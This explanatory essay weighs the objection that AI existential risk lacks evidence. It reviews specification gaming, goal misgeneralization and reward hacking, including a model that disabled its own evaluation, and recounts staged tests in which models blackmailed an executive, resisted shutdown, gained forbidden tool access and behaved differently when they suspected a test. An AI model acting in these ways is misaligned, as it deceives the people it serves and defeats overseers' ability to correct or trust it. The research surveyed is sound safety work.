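# Is AI Risk Purely Speculative? The Objection from Lack of Evidence and the Replies

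## Why skeptics say AI risk lacks evidence

An AI system is misaligned when it competently pursues something its developers or users did not intend. For example, a delivery robot is misaligned if it hides late parcels to keep its delivery record clean, but not if it drops parcels because its grip is weak. Some researchers think that misalignment in very capable systems poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control over the future. Skeptics object that this claim is speculative because no empirical evidence supports it. Defenders of the claim say there is evidence for it.

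The route from a misaligned system to a catastrophe has several steps. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set them out in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction. They argue that nothing holds AI at the human level, so developers who keep going will reach superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity from science to warfare. They also argue that a superintelligence would very likely act in a goal-directed way, that its goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. The wrong goals lead to lethal danger through power-seeking, which means acquiring access, resources or influence because they help with many goals. Money, computers and freedom from interference are useful to a system whatever its goals, so it could ruin humanity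 without hostility, by taking what people need and blocking their attempts to stop it.

There is a track record for the step about capability. Bensinger and colleagues note that in about a year, programs for the board game Go went from losing every match against the weakest professionals to beating the strongest every time. This is evidence about how quickly machines can overtake people, but not about which goals a superintelligence would have.

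The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance above 10% within ten years. Much of the recent skeptical writing is a response to these two claims.

### The objection in premises

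As an argument, the objection runs like this:

1. A risk deserves serious weight only if observation supports it.
2. No observation supports existential risk from misalignment.
3. So that risk is speculative, and policymakers may set it aside.

Skeptics often state Premise 1 as a demand that the evidence be proportionate to the claim. Their main target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in Reason, called the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and said the book instead offered "a daisy chain of thought experiments".

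Premise 2 is less clear than it looks, because skeptics use it for three separate claims:

- *No misalignment*: nobody has seen an AI system competently pursue an unintended goal.
- *No catastrophe*: people have seen misaligned systems, but nothing they have seen points to extinction or a permanent loss of control.
- *No test*: the theory behind the fear fits anything an AI system might do, so no observation could refute it.

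One well-documented failure is enough to refute the "no misalignment" objection, and defenders have a long list of them, but such a failure may not weaken the "no catastrophe" objection. Skeptics who accept the list often discount its entries as toy cases, which appear only in small, simple environments such as video games, or as staged tests, in which researchers wrote a scenario that gave a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. A longer list doesn't answer the "no test" objection unless defenders also say what result would count against their view.

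Hardly anyone argues that there is no misalignment at all. El Louadi (2025), a management scholar at the University of Tunis, comes closest in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He compared the classic doom argument with the record of 2023 to 2025 and listed the present impact of misaligned superintelligence as "None observed." He also found no "autonomous strategic awareness" in current models. Yet he grants that alignment difficulties persist and that models flatter users even when the flattery is false. A model that trades accuracy for approval is arguably already misaligned in a small way, so El Louadi is really denying that any system has a strategy of its own.

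El Louadi described the models of November 2025 as narrow artefacts. Less than a year later, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) cited an internal OpenAI model that had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. That weakens El Louadi's argument about capability but does not affect his point about strategy.

### Parables and predictions

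Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the fullest version of the charge that AI risk claims can't be tested, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three have a stake in the dispute, since they co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and report that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They treated Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the closest thing to a canonical case for doom and searched it for data. One of the book's three parts is a story about a fictional AI named Sable. The chapter with the main argument for expecting misalignment spends roughly 800 words on two aliens discussing Earth and over 1,400 on an invented company training an invented AI. Barnett and colleagues found "effectively zero empirical research" in that chapter on whether current training methods produce alien motives.

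These skeptics ask that predictions about future systems follow from a theory supported by evidence from present ones. They concede that it "would be unreasonable" to demand that someone produce an unfriendly superintelligence to make the case. But they call a theory of deep learning (the training of large neural networks, the method behind current AI) "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligence and none that anyone can check on earlier systems.

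This concession strengthens the objection. On a crude reading, premise 1 would rule out concern about anything that has not happened yet. In the amended version, a risk deserves weight when it follows from a theory that has passed tests on things people can examine now, a standard defenders could meet.

It is less clear that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is untestable. Barnett and colleagues say it makes no testable predictions, but they also say it would most naturally predict that the millions of people who use AI every day would catch systems plotting mass murder, which rarely if ever happens. These claims conflict, because a theory whose prediction failed is testable and wrong. Barnett and colleagues would probably reply that the problem is how Yudkowsky and Soares defend the theory. By their account, the two did not foresee language models that developers could easily make friendly,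 and when such models arrived, they maintained that their theory had allowed for them all along. If so, defenders of the theory could fix this by writing down their predictions beforehand.

Yudkowsky and Soares do claim that present systems support their theory. In an online appendix, they list six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and cheating on coding tasks by an earlier Claude model. They say their theory of alien drives predicts such cases, while the rival theory that AIs are easy to make nice does not. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviour is rare and human-like. Both sides are now arguing about observations, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no observation could bear on the theory.

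Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives, since developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies are compatible with a plot to poison everyone, but without specific evidence of a plot the suspicion is absurd. The comparison shows that compatibility with a sinister motive proves nothing. But the suspicion seems absurd because everybody already knows that almost no coworkers are poisoners. Nobody has that kind of background knowledge about systems more capable than people, and the original dispute is over how likely such systems are to have dangerous goals.

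### The missing route to extinction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, accepts more of the argument for AI risk than most skeptics do. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) grants that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day, but he does not believe that machines are trying to take over, now or anytime soon. Even if they were, and nobody could unplug them, he argues that someone would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence together lead to the death of every human being. He has "never, ever seen anyone from that world" do so with any sophistication, and he adds that the people who imagine a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt so far, but finds its account of the extinction itself weak. Even so, his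 advice on the book, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

Marcus makes an unusual version of the "no catastrophe" claim. He objects to the lack of a worked-out mechanism at least as much as to the lack of an observation, so a defender could in principle satisfy him with a better argument and no new data. His question also covers only part of existential risk, which includes a permanent loss of human control. A system could cause that loss while leaving most people alive.

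Other critics find different gaps in the argument. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agreed that a superintelligence could probably kill us, and thought this the strongest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, though Marcus thinks it the weakest. The reviewer objected that Yudkowsky and Soares leave other assumptions unstated and undefended, but could not say with confidence that those assumptions are false. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, also complained that they do not fully explain some of their premises.

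The psychologist Steven Pinker criticizes the scenarios themselves. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stands by calling most of them "preposterous", starting with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. Two months later, Pinker (2026) opened *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025 in which an AI first brings cures and prosperity and then, in mid-2030, kills almost everyone with biological weapons. This objection too amounts to "no catastrophe". It works well against the particular story, because every added detail also has to come true, which makes any story that detailed improbable. But the chance of some disaster by some route is higher, and ridiculing one story does not measure it. The story's vividness is not evidence for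 the defenders' side either.

### Expert opinion and the published literature

The science writer Philip Ball objects to relying on the judgment of those who know the technology when observations are scarce. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but says Hubinger's figure seems "plucked out of thin air". When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he pointed to a recent hacking incident involving an OpenAI model, and Ball wanted the interviewer to ask whether that was all he had. Ball accepts that the incident happened but denies that it shows how AI could cause extinction, so he too is in the "no catastrophe" camp. In October, Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* attacked the assumption that those who make the technology must know best, and argued that the real dispute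 is more about the industry's framing than about any probability. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, made the related argument that AI researchers trade extinction percentages with no framework for assigning them, and know little about the fields in which they imagine the disaster starting.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, answers part of this in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. The survey is good evidence that the worry does not depend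 on being paid by an AI company. It does not show how the respondents reached their numbers, so Ball's complaint about an unexplained guess applies to their estimates too. But the lack of a method does not mean the estimates are too high, and if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody has shown that it is negligible.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic papers on AI and existential or catastrophic risk and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims." They searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024, found 233 items, and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers after removing duplicates and off-topic work. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper. Some authors assumed that machines will become conscious, left artificial general intelligence undefined, or calculated the probability of events that nobody knows how to model. Almost none discussed the chips, money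 and institutions that any future AI would need. The sample also included skeptics, such as the philosopher David Thorstad, whom the reviewers quote. He asks for extraordinary evidence before anyone believes that machine intelligence will keep growing until it exceeds ours as far as ours exceeds that of mice.

Bareis and colleagues lean towards the view that claims of existential risk from AI can't be tested. They write that such futures can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged more or less plausible. Their review is a fair criticism of the literature on existential risk, but it is weaker as evidence about AI systems. It included only papers whose main subject was existential risk, so it would have excluded an experiment that recorded a misaligned system without discussing extinction. Their search also predates the most capable models, and they acknowledge that much of the debate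 takes place outside peer-reviewed journals.

### What a structural argument can and cannot do

Defenders can also reject premise 1. One commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay argued that if a future technology logically implies a risk, objecting that there is no empirical evidence misses the point. Some dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be trivial to correct, until systems are very capable. The commenter thought that being able to describe how a system might deceive its trainers is reason enough for concern about later systems, even if current models could not carry out the deception.

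Engineers reason this way when they calculate that a bridge will fail under a load it has never carried, though they work from measured strengths of steel. A structural argument can justify concern before any demonstration, but only in proportion to the support for its premises, and some premises of the argument for AI risk are much better supported than others.

Of the claims behind AI risk, the one about capability has the most evidence. Alexander argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that OpenAI's models will at some point surpass human intelligence. Pinker had objected that intelligence is not a single quantity and that any system's knowledge is limited by what it can observe and test. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but he sees no argument that it will do so just short of the human level. His argument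 is the stronger one, given how many earlier predictions of a plateau have failed. But it concerns only ability, so a reader could accept all of it and still expect superintelligence to do what its developers intend.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on an analogy with evolution to argue that an AI's goals will be hard to predict. Nobody watching natural selection could easily have predicted that humans would love ice cream, and they expect the goals that come out of AI training to be just as hard to foresee. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution acts only on the genome, which holds little information compared with a brain, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by small corrections, adjusts every parameter directly. They think a better comparison is a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest and who predictably comes to condemn it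 too. A commenter countered that developers adjust those parameters only through a simple scoring formula and a standard update rule, both of which would fit easily into DNA, so their control is much coarser than it sounds. Researchers will not settle this by analogy, but they can measure how closely a trained system's goals follow its training.

El Louadi, finally, thinks the absence of evidence has itself become evidence. The statistician I. J. Good described a runaway growth of machine intelligence in 1965, and after sixty years without it, or any sign of strategic misalignment, El Louadi calls for a Bayesian update towards skepticism about near-term catastrophe. Bayes' rule gives the size of that update:

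odds after = odds before × P(no sightings, if the danger is real) ÷ P(no sightings, if it is not)

The absence of harm so far lowers the odds that AI is dangerous only if we would expect a real danger to have shown itself by now. A takeover by superintelligence could not have happened before superintelligence existed, so the probability of seeing no takeover so far is close to one whether or not the danger is real, and sixty years without one barely change the odds. But if a theory predicts early signs of danger in weaker systems, their absence counts against it. A skeptic therefore cannot use this argument against a theory while also making the "no test" charge, because if the theory predicts nothing about earlier systems, their good behavior is not evidence against it. Likewise, defenders can claim support from the failures of today's systems only if they would have lowered their estimate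 of the danger had those systems behaved well.

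## Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as evidence

Defenders answer the "no misalignment" claim with recorded failures. Many are cases of specification gaming, in which a system achieves the literal goal of its task, or a high score on it, in a way the designer did not want. Others are goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained on a correct goal learns a different goal that matched it in training, then competently pursues the learned goal in new situations.

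None of the systems in the classic cases could threaten anyone's survival. AISafety.info, a site that explains extinction risk to the public, limits its subject to "future, highly-advanced AI systems that can outsmart humans" (*What is this site about?*). Failures in weaker systems are only indirect evidence of that risk. They can show that ordinary training sometimes produces a capable system with the wrong goal, which is one step in the argument that skeptics call speculative.

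### How a score can reward the wrong thing

Most of the early cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, tries out actions and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. The designer has an outcome in mind but must base the reward on something a computer can measure. Training searches for the strategy that earns the highest reward, and the calculation doesn't include how well that strategy serves the designer. So if some strategy earns a high reward but serves the designer badly, a good enough search will tend to find it.

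*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. Once somebody has seen the flipped block, it is obvious that a better reward would also have required the top face to be above the bottom one, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

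The best-known case is a boat race that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a game that most people understand as a race to the finish. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect racing well. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its turns to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

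Circling also earned more points than any boat could by completing the course normally, so the agent had not failed to learn the game. More training on the same score would have given it no incentive to head for the finish.

The boat counts as an example of misalignment even if, as a skeptic could say, it did exactly what its designers told it to do. Misalignment is a mismatch between what the designers wanted and what the system does, regardless of who is to blame. Krakovna and colleagues partly agree with the skeptic, because they blame the reward rather than the learning algorithm. They also note that a clever loophole is a good sign for someone who only wants to test algorithms.

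Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps the standard list of specification gaming examples. She started it in April 2018 with 30 examples, most of which came from existing collections, and anyone can submit more through a form. She checks that each entry meets the stated objective but defeats the designer's purpose, and that it is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. The list had around 60 entries by April 2020 and more than 70 by 2023, when she discussed it in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*. In one entry, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

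The list shows that specification gaming happens in many settings, but not how often, because nobody submits the training runs that went well. It is better evidence about foresight, since dozens of different loopholes suggest that designers regularly fail to foresee them, even though the fix for each is obvious afterwards.

Specification gaming may get worse as systems become more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied reward hacking, which is specification gaming of a training reward. They built four environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability, for example by changing model size and training length. The more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse by the true one. This counts against the hope that such failures will disappear as systems improve. However, the study kept the flawed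 rewards fixed as the agents improved, while real developers can improve their rewards too.

### When the reward is right and the goal is still wrong

A correct reward does not guarantee the intended goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the failure by what a trained system does in a situation that differs from its training. Goal misgeneralization occurs if:

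- the system is still capable of achieving the intended goal;
- its behaviour does not fit that goal;
- its behaviour does fit some other goal.

The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally, or to want anything.

One of their examples shows how goal misgeneralization differs from incompetence. Another team had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, rewarding each correct visit and penalizing each wrong one. During training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a failure of ability. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it steered skilfully past every obstacle but followed the partner and kept incurring penalties. It did far worse than an agent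 moving at random, even though it could observe its own negative rewards.

Unlike the boat, which earned a very high reward because the reward itself was wrong, the sphere agent earned a very low one because the reward was right but the agent had learned to follow its partner instead.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, an agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places at test time, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

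Langosco and colleagues then checked what the agent had learned instead of "get the coin". To test whether it was heading for the end wall or simply moving right, they made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time.

A later experiment shows how easy it is to miss this failure by looking only at the success rate. In *CoinRun* (2023), researchers trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. In testing, it got the coin 59% of the time, but a baseline agent got it 55.5% of the time. Anything that runs across a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident. The researchers thought the small difference might only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

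Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a language model without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks the user for the values of exactly two unknowns and then evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher then did well on expressions with one or three unknowns. But when a user asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer, although the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. It had learned the goal of asking at least one question.

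Shah and colleagues' other language-model case is much weaker, and they list it only as a possible example of goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative whatever the request. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded this kind of answer.

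### Did anyone predict this?

Barnett and colleagues complained that the theory behind AI risk makes no predictions testable on existing systems. Goal misgeneralization is a partial counterexample. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of the worry back to at least 2016, years before their experiments. One of those experiments followed a proposal Barnett himself made in 2019. An agent in a maze earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a useful strategy. When the ratio was reversed at test, the agent went out of its way to gather keys it could never use.

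People described this failure before experimenters found it, but the prediction was modest. Shah and colleagues say their account predicts only that training can produce either the intended goal or a wrong one, not which it will produce. They also admit that they designed many of their examples to display the failure, so those examples are poor evidence of how common it is. A theory of catastrophe requires the wrong goal to be likely, and these experiments were not designed to measure that likelihood.

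### Toy cases and easy fixes

Skeptics can accept all of this and still object that the failures are toy cases and easy to fix.

Evidence suggests that more varied training can reduce these failures. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the failure rate fell sharply, and more randomization reduced it further. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that kept collecting shields long after it had destroyed every monster, because its training episodes lasted only 25 steps and monsters were almost always present. An agent trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and behaved properly.

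Other cases were harder to fix. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position across a wider area during training, the agent still relied on location until the area was quite large.

All these repairs also depended on knowing which feature to vary, which the experimenters knew because they had fixed the coin's position themselves. Developers of a system for the real world would have to guess which of the many things that stayed constant in training might change later. Shah and colleagues give the absence of a pandemic or a major war as examples. Sometimes the system itself causes the change. In another of their simulations, an agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly as fewer were left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward.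 Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and spent a long time with almost no reward before it learned to chop less. In a version where the trees could not grow back from nothing, it drove them extinct.

Human feedback, another common remedy, has a similar weakness. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of it might have stopped the boat from circling. But Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained on human judgments to grasp an object, and instead learned to hover between the object and the camera so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. Developers can usually fix a failure they have noticed and understood, but the experiments are much less reassuring about failures that nobody has noticed.

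The objection that specification gaming is mostly seen in toy environments was largely fair in 2023, when Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* found that most clear cases came from them. The main exception was a screening system used in American hospitals, which developers had trained to predict the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they were. Because unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients, the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. It did real harm because it predicted cost well and cost was a poor measure of illness. But it only made predictions and had no plan, so it is better evidence that proxies go wrong than that machines will pursue goals of their own.

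### Reward hacking in language models

Specification gaming has since appeared in systems that people use for serious work. *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, a 2023 paper in the philosophy journal Synthese, argued that large language models, as well as agents that play games, are sometimes misaligned. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory*, published in May 2025, describes a newer case involving software. Sakana AI, a Japanese startup, announced a model that was supposedly 100 times faster than existing tools at programming in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running code on its chips, but the model had exploited a bug and disabled the evaluation meant to measure it.

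As in the boat race, the developers trusted a score, and the system found a way to score highly without doing the work. This time the system was commercial, and the developers announced the result publicly before anyone caught the mistake. Transformer points out that nobody showed the episode did any harm. But it is hard to call a commercial coding system a toy, and nobody had written a scenario to tempt it into cheating.

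*Reward Hacking*, an article in an online wiki about AI risk, collects results from several leading models. It credits METR, an organization that tests AI models, with a 2025 finding that one model "eventually reward-hacked in every run". For Anthropic's models, it relies on the company's own reports and lists similar behaviour as "elevated" in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and "present" in Claude 4, which it describes as solving problems in subversive ways. These labels don't give rates, and the METR result doesn't show how often models cheat in everyday work, because a model that games every run of one test may rarely do so elsewhere. The article also claims that reward hacking is happening "across virtually all AI systems", which is a far broader claim than results from a handful of models can support.

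These cases show that specification gaming cannot be dismissed as something that happens only in toy systems. They are weaker evidence of goal misgeneralization, because a model that cheats on a coding test may be pursuing exactly what its training rewarded. In that case, its developers need to fix a faulty score. The coin and cheese experiments are still the clearest examples of a system learning the wrong goal from a correct reward.

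### How strong is the evidence?

Hadshar graded the evidence for specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and power-seeking separately. She drew on published research, a database of recorded cases and interviews with six researchers who work on existential risk from AI. She interviewed no skeptics, so her doubts about the defenders' evidence are more telling.

She thought the evidence for specification gaming was strong, both in AI and in human institutions such as schools and hospitals, which learn to hit targets at the expense of their purpose. She did not think this evidence settled whether the problem would ever become extreme enough to threaten humanity.

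Hadshar considered the evidence for goal misgeneralization weaker. The examples were few, all came from demonstrations rather than systems in use, and none had caused real-world harm. They also showed only how systems behaved, and nobody could look inside an agent to confirm that it had learned a goal rather than a crude rule that produces similar behavior.

Langosco and colleagues had tried to make that distinction precise. They calculated how probable a recorded path through a small grid would be if the system that produced it was pursuing a goal, and how probable if it was following a fixed rule. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that got stuck. But the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, and it still relies only on behaviour. Hadshar allows that this may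 not matter much, since a capable system that acts on the wrong goal is misaligned in practice whatever is going on inside it.

Hadshar found strong theoretical arguments for power-seeking in AI, including mathematical proofs that, under certain assumptions, seeking power helps with most goals. But outside toy environments, she knew of no AI system that had sought power in pursuit of a misaligned goal. Language models had written that they would like more power, but they may only have been repeating patterns in their training text. She suggested that the systems of the time might not have been capable or goal-directed enough to seek power. That would explain the lack of observed cases, but we would also expect to see none if the theory were wrong.

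Krakovna gave AI Impacts a similar assessment. She put the chance that AI causes extinction within 15 years at around 10%, and said that her view of the risk rested about 60% on conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples, so her own list was not the main reason for her concern. She was also unsure how far AI systems would come to pursue goals, and saw no convincing evidence that language models did.

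Both assessments date from 2023, before the models behind the security incidents of July 2026. OpenAI's o1 showed an early sign of change. According to Transformer, OpenAI reported that during an evaluation o1 gained access to tools it was not supposed to have, in a way that reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence", the technical name for the reasoning behind power-seeking. This caused no harm, but Hadshar had found no similar behavior outside toy environments.

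## Whether misbehaviour in recent models was staged or benign

By 2025, people who took AI risk seriously could point to language models that had blackmailed people and resisted being switched off. Skeptics reply that researchers staged these situations, and that the models' conduct was harmless or a misunderstanding. This is a strong answer to much of the 2025 evidence, but it fits the events of July 2026 less well because nobody had planned them.

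### The blackmail test

The best-known staged test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025). Researchers gave 16 leading models from several companies the job of handling email at a fictional firm. In the main version, the instructions told the model to serve American interests. The model then read that the firm was adopting a more global strategy, that an executive would replace it that day with a model that favoured the new strategy, and that the executive was having an affair. Nobody told the model to blackmail him, but Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 96 of 100 trials, GPT-4.1 in 80, GPT-4o in 15 and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

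The researchers then tested a version in which the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would share the firm's priorities. Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive 86% of the time, but GPT-4.1's rate fell to about zero, which suggests that GPT-4.1 had been pursuing its assigned goal, not trying to save itself. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. An explicit order not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Opus 4's rate in the main version from 96% to 37%.

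Skeptics can object to how the researchers built the scenario. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also closed off the honest options by implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody could reach the rest of the board. Fortune (2025) quoted their admission that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". The researchers knew of no similar case in real use.

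The 96% is therefore the rate of blackmail under pressure that the researchers had tuned to produce it, not an estimate of how often an office assistant would blackmail somebody. But they tuned it only on Claude models, and several other companies' models behaved much the same way, so the result is not unique to Claude.

### The shutdown test

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, asked models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, it warned them that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews Palisade's fuller study of thirteen models, in which the three most capable resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told models to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Grok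 4's rate fell to 2% after Palisade added that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Thorstad, a skeptic, reads most of these results as evidence against widespread resistance, since the resistance that persisted came largely from one model on one task.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two researchers at Google DeepMind, found that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a will to survive. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they rebuilt the shutdown test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted the model as compliant only if it went straight ahead with the step that would shut it down.

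| What the model read | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance notice that it should allow a shutdown | 84% |
| A clear statement that shutdown mattered more than the maths | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown order after the maths | 100% |

The model complied every time it learned that it would be wiped and replaced, which is when a survival instinct should have been strongest. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the model had received two conflicting instructions and could not tell which took priority. They classed the behaviour as an accident risk, not misalignment.

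Palisade's researchers agree that the models resist shutdown largely in order to finish the task, and say they never claimed that the models had a survival drive. But Palisade's clearer instructions did not eliminate resistance in every model, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda confirmed that those instructions worked less well than the ones they wrote themselves. Palisade's researchers also argue that anyone who tries enough prompts will find one that removes a given behaviour, and that finding it doesn't explain why the behaviour occurred.

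The remaining disagreement is whether resisting shutdown to finish a task is worrying in itself. One commenter on the DeepMind analysis said that this is exactly the reasoning behind power-seeking, which does not require a model to value its own survival. Someone from the DeepMind side replied that a sentence of plain English had overridden the behaviour, and that people should fear a lasting goal that nobody gave the model. The experiment can't settle that argument, though it is decent evidence that models will protect their ability to finish a task. It provides almost no evidence that they care about surviving.

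Self-preservation is harder to rule out in the blackmail test, because Opus 4 blackmailed the executive even without an assigned goal. Anthropic's researchers could not say why, but they suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the firm's interests and distrust of the set-up.

### Reading motives into transcripts

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warn against this kind of guesswork in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They want research on scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

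Summerfield and colleagues' criticism applies to some of the evidence more than the rest. In the blackmail test, one model wrote that "Self-preservation is critical". That line is an anecdote that readers could easily mistake for a confession. The blackmail rates are stronger evidence, because the study ran a hundred trials per model and included a control version without the motives. The study is weaker on theory, because it establishes what triggers the behaviour but not what the behaviour consists of. The shutdown dispute supports the criticism more directly, because a few extra control experiments made it hard to defend many people's interpretation that the model wanted to live.

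Barnett and colleagues accept that models have done harmful things, but describe the conduct as rare and "distinctly human, not alien". For example, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", it was echoing a real person's antisemitism. According to Fortune (2026), University of California researchers found in another staged test that models acted to keep other models from being shut down, and similarly suggested that the models might be reproducing a human instinct to protect others.

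If models learn to misbehave from human text, their misbehaviour is poor evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of alien drives. But this explanation isn't very reassuring. People blackmail each other, and a commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out that a human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster, probably through ordinary selfishness.

The claim that misbehaviour is rare was well supported in 2025, when Transformer reported that deceptive behaviour was rare outside the lab. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the staged cases "stress tests, not ordinary interactions". It notes that no study has shown a lasting malign goal in a deployed model, but still treats the staged cases as early warnings.

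Defenders of staged tests usually answer that the tests are meant to show that something can happen, not how often it does. This is right, but it limits what they can claim. The blackmail emails show that safety training had not ruled out such conduct. Estimating how often it would happen in real offices would also require knowing how often an assistant is threatened, knows a damaging secret and has no honest options left, all at the same time.

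### When a model suspects a test

Another weakness of staged tests is that models can notice they are being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness when it shows in a model's reasoning or conduct.

In a further version of the blackmail test, Anthropic's researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or in real use before acting. Over 500 trials, it labelled the situation a test in 64.8% and real in 21.4%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the trials it labelled tests and 55.1% of those it labelled real.

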